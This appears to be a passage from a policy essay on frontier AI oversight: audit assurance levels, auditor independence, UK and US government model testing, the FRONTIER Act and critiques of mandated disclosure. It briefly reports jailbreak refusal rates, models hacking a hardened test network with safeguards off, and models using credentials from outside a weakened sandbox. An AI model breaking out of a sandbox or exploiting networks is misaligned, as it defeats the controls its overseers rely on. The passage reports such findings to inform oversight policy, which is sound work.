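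They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, which they define as those no more than a year behind the best systems. They also recommend that the leaders soon move to AAL-2. A leader could be defined as a company that has, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. AAL-4 is for situations of deep distrust, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping an agreement on AI safety.

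METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. In another review, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

For the largest companies, the shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle to audits than cost. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue that spent $5 million a year on audits would be spending 0.1% of its revenue.

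### One safety claim at each level

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement on OpenAI's test, but readers can't tell from the percentages how hard the attacks were.

At AAL-1, auditors could try their own secret jailbreaks for a few weeks. If Astra refused about as often as OpenAI reported, the claim would look sound. But the auditors would still be trusting OpenAI's account of how it chose its test prompts and which results it left out.

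At AAL-2, inspectors could rerun a sample of OpenAI's tests, read the logs and interview the staff responsible. They might discover that the company had run several versions of the test and reported the most flattering one. They would also compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the tested model.

An audit at AAL-3 would show whether the claim stays true. If OpenAI released an update that made Astra more compliant, automated monitoring would flag the change and the certificate would lapse until someone reviewed the model again. Auditors would also see versions made for particular customers and for internal use, to which the 91.5% may not apply. At AAL-4, they would assume that OpenAI might be lying and search the hardware records for computing power that could be running a secret copy without safeguards.

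Even a perfect audit of the number wouldn't show that it is good enough. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, but someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Existing laws mostly leave that to the company, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy can honestly pass a company with a bad policy.

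### Who pays the auditor

Companies that hire auditors prefer lenient ones. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, and a strict audit could have cost it both fees. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking. Financial audits also have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes that is their purpose.

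A related problem arose in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

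To prevent the same thing in AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with a basic qualification and endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, inspect audits and revoke credentials. Its standards would need government approval, and many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. People who moved between auditing and AI companies would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

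These rules will be hard to apply in such a small field. Auditors in other industries may treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. If all its clients paid the same fees, an audit firm would need at least seven to stay below 15%. But there are few frontier AI companies to audit. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the most advanced end (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher in AI, though a firm could also stay under it by taking on other kinds of work.

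People also move quickly into AI companies and government. Of the contributors to the Carnegie study of SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under the law.

Someone other than the developer could pay for the audit. The options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and business customers in regulated sectors. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if the auditor misses a danger. But insurers are better placed to cover everyday business losses than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, so insurer funding works least well where the stakes are highest. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between the options, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

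Even if a neutral party paid evaluators, they would still depend on companies for access. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to examine its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Only a legal right of access would remove that pressure, and voluntary audits don't give evaluators that right.

### Government testing in Britain and the United States

A government tester doesn't need the developer's money, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they don't want one institution to control all oversight and because most governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology. The UK AI Security Institute is a partial exception, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

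On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published its tests of two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The tests used a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The institute said this supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that, without much human direction, can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that level. The British tests gave the public a second opinion from people who had used the model with its safeguards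 off, which ordinary customers can't do.

The AI Security Institute also published the test's limits. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results don't reflect performance with cyber safeguards switched on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

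These details help to explain an apparent disagreement between experts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Both evaluators could be right, because evasion matters much less on a network that nobody is defending, and Irregular found that Astra succeeded at only 52% of its evasion tests, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If each evaluator had published only a verdict, readers could not have worked out why the two seemed to disagree.

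The American arrangement is much harder to judge. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

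American officials may be testing models as thoroughly as British officials do, but outsiders can't tell, so a model's release after government testing gives them little reason to think it is safe. If the government held back a developer's model, the developer would also find it hard to show that it had been treated worse than a rival. Keeping the tests themselves secret can be justified, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which kinds of risk the government examines or who makes the decision.

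### The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would license private verification organisations to inspect the largest developers. The bill is a stand-alone measure drawn from the earlier Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Fathom (2026), one of whose staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, welcomed it as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

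Under the US House of Representatives bill, an organisation applying for a licence would submit its methods and staff qualifications to the Commerce Department, which would have to find it independent of the AI industry. The largest developers would have to give the licensed organisation they chose unredacted records and access to systems and staff, including for models in internal use. The organisation would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the organisation would have to report this within seven days. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

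An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a reason to be candid about the problems it finds. But the developer still chooses the organisation, and the bill doesn't arrange for anyone else to pay it, so a federally licensed organisation could have the same conflict of interest that Andersen had with Enron.

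The bill would also protect these organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Brundage and colleagues see a need for some protection, because a small auditor might otherwise refuse the riskiest clients, but they would make it conditional on good practice. The bill would protect even careless organisations from liability.

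The organisations would decide whether a model has acceptable protection, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Experts can estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to say how much economic benefit would justify that chance. The public therefore needs to see the reasoning behind such a judgement, even if it can't see all of the evidence.

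Within 30 days the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge an excessive redaction, and the department could read the original to settle the dispute. This improves on SB 53, under which no official routinely reviews redactions. However, journalists and researchers couldn't start a review, and material the department received would be exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests.

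### Proving a fact without showing the data

Engineers are working on ways to check claims without trusting an auditor with the developer's secrets. One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the evaluator supplies encrypted questions. The processor decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the result that both sides agreed to release. It also signs a statement of which program it ran. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them, and the evaluator never sees the model's weights.

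Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tried confidential inspection with Anthropic and the UK institute, using its PySyft software and NVIDIA's H100 chips. So far the trials have covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use. Both sides must also trust the chip and its manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. To prove the refusal rate, OpenAI would first publish a digital fingerprint of Astra's weights, then run the test and produce a proof that the model with that fingerprint achieved 91.5% under a stated scoring program. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Researchers are developing these proofs for properties such as privacy and fairness, but producing them still takes too much computing to be practical at scale.

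Both methods confirm only the statement that somebody chose to test. A valid proof of a 91.5% refusal rate wouldn't show that the jailbreaks were difficult, or that the company had no other model with weaker safeguards. Ruling out another model would require an account of how the company had used all its computing power, which is also hard to verify. And no proof can establish whether staff feel free to object to a release.

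For now, older methods are more practical. Companies considering a merger let a separate team read sensitive files in a controlled room, and American regulators place inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest banks. AI auditors could work the same way, although the developer would have to trust them to keep its secrets.

### What has to be public for an audit to be believed

Confidential inspection doesn't remove the need for publication. Brundage and colleagues say their proposals benefit from detailed transparency laws, because companies would otherwise make too few significant claims for auditors to check. They also want the public to get a standard summary of each audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. Under their proposals, then, only the evidence used to check a company's claims would stay private.

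Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that a finding means little on its own. An auditor could conclude that "the safeguards are adequate" after three weeks with one model or two years with all of them. Companies may also fix problems before an audit comes out, which is good for safety but can make a careless company look as reliable as a careful one. Partnership on AI's complaint about laws that send information to private readers applies fully to an audit whose only published result is a pass.

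Evaluators have started to set a minimum standard themselves. Eight organisations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues explain that its first standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity, conflicts of interest, the scope of the work, limits on access and any restrictions on publication. These seem like the right things to start with, because each helps readers judge how far to trust the evaluator's conclusion without helping an attacker.

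The audit report should also state the exact claim that the auditor checked, since a vague claim is easy to confirm, and the version of the system they examined. It should list what the auditor took on trust and record any disagreement with the company that they couldn't resolve. Because developers often alter their systems, it should also say what change would make the conclusion out of date.

The British tests meet much of this standard. The FRONTIER Act would require most of it, including a description of methods and any limits on access, though developers could redact parts of the public version. As of early November, the American testing framework met none of it.

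Methods are the hardest part to publish in full. A general description would let readers judge whether the approach was sensible, but not whether the auditor carried it out properly. A second auditor with the same access, preferably one chosen by neither the company nor the first auditor, could repeat the main steps and publish whether they produced the same result.

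## The case that disclosure rules change little

Supporters of publication and of audits both assume that companies behave better once outsiders know the truth about them. Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, disputed that assumption in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They wrote about loans, surgery and online contracts, but the laws they criticised have the same basic design as SB 53. The government requires the better-informed party to disclose standard information and leaves everyone else to use it.

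### Why mandated disclosure so often fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred disclosure laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They argue that such a law works only if a long series of people do difficult jobs well. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to collect it and explain it honestly, and readers have to find it, understand it and work out what it means for their own decision. If there were six such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time.

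The main weakness of disclosure is that readers can absorb only so much. A disclosure short enough to absorb leaves out something that matters to somebody. A system card can run to two hundred pages, and even much shorter disclosures can be too long. The warnings that American police give suspects average 96 words, and research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite suggests that people can probably take in fewer than 75.

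Disclosures also compete with one another for attention. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2015 essay, describes a mortgage form that the US consumer finance regulator had simplified using experiments. The form did well in the laboratory, but real borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they sign for a loan, and no single agency can reduce that number. A parent who got a child protection plan from every app on a child's phone would have the same problem.

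Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it costs the government almost nothing and has few opponents. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the template for most later consumer credit laws, 92 to 0. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to conclude that it needs more detail or better wording, and they rarely question disclosure itself. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would often repeal such laws without replacing them, since "nothing necessarily needs to replace something that doesn't work." They think people facing a hard choice want advice more than data. They accept that very simple disclosures, such as hygiene grades in restaurant windows, sometimes succeed.

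This argument is strong for informed choice, where every parent has to understand the document, but accountability may need only one attentive reader. If 50 journalists, researchers and watchdogs each had an independent 5% chance of noticing that a company had broken its safety framework, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would notice. Their chances aren't independent, because they tend to look for the same things, but the odds are still much better than if 50 parents each had to notice for themselves.

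Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that intermediaries can do their work without disclosure laws. This is often true of AI products on sale too. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts that the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Common Sense Media did not need a mandatory report to reach that rating. But a watchdog can't sign up to test a model that a developer uses only internally, or count incidents that only the company has seen.

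In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, accuses the two professors of overreach. He says they ignore the success of fuel economy figures, Energy Star labels, greenhouse gas reporting and audited company accounts. Some of his examples don't help the case for publication, since Energy Star is voluntary and tax returns, which he also mentions, go to the government in confidence. His better point is that preparing a disclosure makes a company examine itself, which could improve its conduct even if nobody read the result. He gives no measurements of this effect, but it is plausible for a safety framework, since a company has to decide on its thresholds before it can publish them.

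### Seeing a system without being able to change it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that calls for transparency usually assume that observing a system produces insight, and that insight gives people the knowledge to govern it. They list ten ways these assumptions can fail.

Disclosure rules may change little because the people who see the information may have no power over the company. Exposure shames a company into changing only if it is vulnerable to shame, and data brokers, which trade in personal information, have carried on through years of criticism. If bad conduct continues after everyone knows about it, the public may become more cynical. A company can also hide an important fact by publishing it among thousands of unimportant ones.

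Access may not bring understanding either. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could see the whole system but could not say exactly where the error arose. Companies also change their systems constantly, so even a complete view of a system's code and data would show it at only one moment. More information can also make users worse at detecting a system's errors, according to research on information overload cited in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025).

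Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across a system, at its staff, users, data and rules, not only inside its software. In discussing audits, Brundage and colleagues similarly warned against judging a whole company from one model. Ananny and Crawford call transparency insufficient, but they don't want secrecy. They treat each limit of transparency as a guide to what else accountability requires. For example, if exposure fails because a company can ignore it, the remedy has to address the company's power.

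### When publication replaces stronger rules

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think useless disclosure laws often do harm, because lawmakers who have passed one regard the problem as solved and don't attempt anything harder. Disclosure can also weaken existing protections. American courts may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term partly because the company hid it. Once the company has handed over the required form, the term is no longer hidden, even if the customer never read it. A chatbot company might similarly defend itself in court by pointing to a published warning.

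Companies may also publish to look responsible, which critics call transparency-washing. Supporters of disclosure take this seriously. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the Stanford scorecard, acknowledges that companies can game transparency and often keep bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them.

Disclosure may have displaced a stronger rule in New York. In late 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the RAISE Act passed by the state's legislature because it would have required reasonable safeguards and kept developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The March 2026 amendments replaced these requirements with ones modelled on SB 53, California's disclosure law. But Governor Hochul had found the original duties too vague, and a more demanding California bill had been vetoed. Without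 the option of a disclosure law, New York might have ended up with no law at all, so the example doesn't prove that disclosure displaced a better rule.

### Three gaps in data transparency laws

The most detailed critique of AI disclosure is *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by ten Stanford researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the California report. They examine laws on training data, such as California's AB 2013, and identify three fallacies behind them. But they regard disclosure as a necessary first step and want lawmakers to design it better.

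Lawmakers often require information that can't achieve the law's purpose. Shen and colleagues call this the specification gap, and to show it they divide data transparency into two kinds of description and three kinds of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | A goal it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, dataset information | Sources, size, processing, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material | Choosing a product whose maker says it avoids personal data |
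| 1b, supply chain information | How the company collected or licensed the data, and how it treated the workers who labelled them | Choosing a product whose maker pays those workers fairly |
| 2a, membership access | A yes or no answer on whether a particular document is in the data | Finding out whether a model trained on your own writing |
| 2b, subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Judging whether the data represent a population |
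| 2c, full access | All the data for one or more stages of development | Making that judgement without relying on the company's choice of samples |

AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its training datasets include any personal information. Google has answered that some of its datasets do, which tells someone almost nothing about whether their own information was used. To find that out, they need membership access, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it.

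Questioning a model is a poor substitute for seeing its training data. A model may have memorised a passage without ever repeating it, so failing to get the passage from the model doesn't show that it was absent from the data. A word-for-word repetition doesn't prove that the passage was present either, because models can assemble some passages from fragments of other texts.

The same gap applies to the contamination of safety tests, an issue that defenders of AB 2013 raised in the appeals court. According to the Stanford analysis, a company's description of how it processes its data can offer some assurance that a test's questions were not in the training data, but checking for particular questions requires membership access.

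The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well the United States polices those labels. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random sampling to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labelling, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

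These figures show that a familiar, standardised label can remain in use for decades with little checking, even though government chemists can measure vitamins far more easily than anyone can verify a developer's account of its training data. They don't show that half of all labels are worthless, since the 1994 samples are old, the 48% covers just two vitamins, and the FDA can send a warning letter without going to court.

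Private lawsuits fill only part of the gap. Consumers have no federal right to sue over a false food label, but competitors do. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the juice company POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola over a label. Competitors could help police AI companies too, but they may stay quiet if they make similar claims themselves.

Enforcement of AB 2013 is especially weak. The law names no enforcement agency, and the general law California would probably use carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A frank answer about copyrighted data could expose a developer to a much more expensive lawsuit, so the developer may rationally prefer a vague answer and a small risk of a fine. SB 53 is better designed, since it puts the Attorney General in charge of enforcement and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

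Even accurate, well-policed information may not change a company's conduct. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap, and closing it requires that readers understand the information, have a better product to switch to, and put pressure on companies that pushes them in the intended direction.

The second condition may be the hardest to meet for training data. If every model that writes news well has learned from copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no alternative. The third can also fail. After the United States required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky for companies than leaving it out. People with sesame allergies got more warnings and had fewer foods they could trust. A developer could likewise warn that its chatbot may be unsuitable for minors in every respect, which would protect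 the company but leave parents unable to compare products.

### Sceptics who want binding duties

Some people conclude from these failures that the law should regulate conduct directly. One option is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A company that didn't take them would break the law, regardless of what it had published.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a duty for chatbots in November 2026. Companies would have to design and run their products to prevent and reduce reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards without their parents knowing. A published plan would do little for those teenagers, because it would reassure their parents but the teenagers choose which chatbot to use.

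The group had made a related criticism of SB 53 a year earlier, calling it "a good first step" but an inadequate model for the whole country, partly because companies set their own standards. If a company discovered a serious danger in a model already on sale, SB 53 itself would not require the company to reduce it. The group also wanted federal officials to have the power to set standards and respond to emergencies.

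Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating draft legislation on the most advanced AI models. The draft would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

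All of this was still under negotiation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published a text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face difficulty because the senators disagreed about how far it should go. A House Democrat has separately proposed a draft that would make it easier for people to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

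A duty of care also has weaknesses. Courts may take years to decide what "reasonable" means, and they award damages only after someone has been harmed. A company that has run out of money may never pay them. Character.AI, which faces claims that its companion chatbots contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its technology will probably survive under licence. The Senate's proposed power to block a release would let officials act before harm occurs, but they could use it well only if they learned of the danger in time.

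### Sceptics who want fewer rules

Business groups draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other associations opposed SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots and children, unless legislators amended it. At the time, the bill required yearly risk assessments, public disclosure of safety assessments, and audits. The Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) sets out their reasons.

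The groups first object to the cost of audits. In their letter, they write that companies audited under the EU's Digital Services Act have spent millions on outside fees and have to start a new audit as soon as the last one ends. They add that few firms are qualified to do the audits, and that auditors can't apply a standard such as severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child," because children differ so much in age and resilience. They also worry about penalties, since the bill would count every missed notice to a child as a separate violation.

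The letter gives no breakdown of the millions, and how much of a burden they are depends on the company's revenue. A $2 million audit would cost 20% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but a tiny share for a leading AI developer. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt small companies or give them a cheaper procedure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also found that reporting rules burden small organisations most, and noted that New York City applied its calorie-labelling law only to chains of 15 or more restaurants.

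The groups also object to overlapping laws. California had enacted another companion chatbot law, SB 243, only the previous autumn, and other states were copying it. The groups wanted legislators to learn from that law before adding more. Similar complaints motivate the proposals in Congress to override state laws. But conflicting laws are a reason for uniform rules, which could be strict or lenient. The Senate draft would combine a national duty of care with an override of some state laws on catastrophic risk. The House discussion draft of June 2026 also included an override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

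The letter's most interesting objection is that publishing detailed risk assessments would discourage companies from writing candid ones, because lawyers would use them in court. This could well happen, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that disclosure changes little, since a published assessment could then help an injured family win a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to publish test results and the safeguards they adopted, while leaving internal deliberations private. That would let staff speculate freely about what might go wrong without letting the company hide what it had measured.

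### The evidence a duty of care would need

To enforce a duty of care, someone has to show what harm the company could foresee and what it did to prevent it. The Senate negotiators, who seem to have recognised this, discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and would have companies demonstrate reasonable care through child-safety evaluations with publicly reported results, so its alternative to relying on disclosure still includes disclosure.

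Regulators and courts needn't always rely on public evidence. A regulator can demand records in confidence, and a court can order a company to give internal documents to the plaintiffs suing it. Published results would still help a court decide what counts as reasonable. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 3% of test conversations about self-harm, and its maker argues that nobody could do better. If three competitors had published rates below 1% on the same test, a judge could see that the argument was weak. Without published results, the plaintiffs would have to get comparable figures from companies they weren't suing. The comparison could also help the company, because a poor result might look reasonable if the whole industry did badly.

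Better design could close much of the specification and enforcement gaps. Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure serve one clear purpose and appear in a common format on a single website. They call for a named agency with enough staff to check disclosures and the ability to impose penalties that match the scale of the violation. They also want disclosures to serve intermediaries who can explain them to the public, which answers part of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint about overload. Technical research could also help. For example, a writer could plant a unique phrase in a document and later test whether a model had learned it, without access to the developer's files.

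The impact gap is harder to close by improving the document. A standard table of failure rates could help a parent choose between two chatbots if one were clearly safer. If every chatbot performed badly, the parent could only keep the child off them. Making the products safer would take a binding duty or a regulator with the power to act.

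## Can outsiders check a safety claim from what is published?

A court that compares chatbots by their published failure rates has to trust the companies, because each one tested its own chatbot. Publication gives outsiders something to check, but how much they can check depends on what the documents contain and whether they can use the model.

Checking a safety claim takes four steps. First, a reader has to find a claim specific enough that some observation could show it to be false. The reader then has to see the method, including which model the company tested, on what, and how it scored the answers. Next, someone outside the company has to repeat the test and get roughly the same result. Finally, someone has to judge whether the result carries over to real use, where customers give the model tasks that no tester thought of.

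A published document can tell outsiders what the safety claim is and how it was tested. They also need the model and the test material to repeat the test, and evidence of what happened after release to judge whether the claim holds in real use.

### Whether the promises are definite

Companies' safety frameworks make many claims about what the company will do, and many are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

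Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by adopting practices already in use. Such a company would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, because no company does risk analysis well.

Outsiders struggle to check safety claims mostly because of how companies word them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" that have no measurable definition. For big decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate." A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors,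 so their commitments can weaken if competitors take more risk, even when the text stays the same.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have limits. They assessed what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades to develop the practices used as the benchmark. But the study includes the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can see exactly where they disagree.

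### Whether the methods are public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, is the broadest measure of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a test of whether a company has disclosed a particular thing, and comes with notes on what would count and an example of a good answer. The indicators cover the data and computing power that went into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release.

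The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For the other six companies in the index, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78; Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36; and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The developers of the best-known models were in the middle or bottom group.

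Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

Most companies published many evaluations, but companies often explained their methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. An outsider who repeated a test and got the same score therefore couldn't rule out that the model had seen the questions in training.

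The index counts disclosures and doesn't measure safety. Many of its indicators, such as those on energy use, have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but not that IBM's models are safer than Google's.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but changes in the method and in the companies assessed explain part of the rise and fall. The 2024 average rose partly because companies could earn points that year by submitting information they had never published before. In 2025, the researchers changed the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the drop from 2024 would be roughly half as large.

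Two findings are better evidence of a real decline than the averages. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that a tougher marking scheme can't explain. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports on its website that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The 2025 scores came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect, so they mostly describe what companies chose to publish. They are a useful baseline for judging the law, but not evidence of its results.

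### What companies publish after release

Readers can learn more from test results if the company also publishes what happened once people started using the model. In its 2026 review of 13 organisations, Partnership on AI looked at four ways of doing this: sharing information on use, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. It rated "practice leaders" and the rest of the field in words rather than numerical scores.

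Partnership on AI rated the leaders' progress "significant" on information about use and "moderate" on the other three practices. It rated the rest of the field "moderate" on research and feedback but "limited" on incidents. On information about use, the rest of the field is rated "limited" in one version of the results and "moderate" in another. The difference doesn't affect the broad finding, but it shows that the ratings are imprecise.

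Incident reporting matters most for checking safety claims, and it is the only practice on which the leaders got no more than "moderate" and everyone else got "limited." Companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other safety problems. Partnership on AI found that companies that host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, so technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the gaps.

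### Checking one number

Anthropic made a definite safety claim, for example, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It tested whether the model would stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program. The testers had deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

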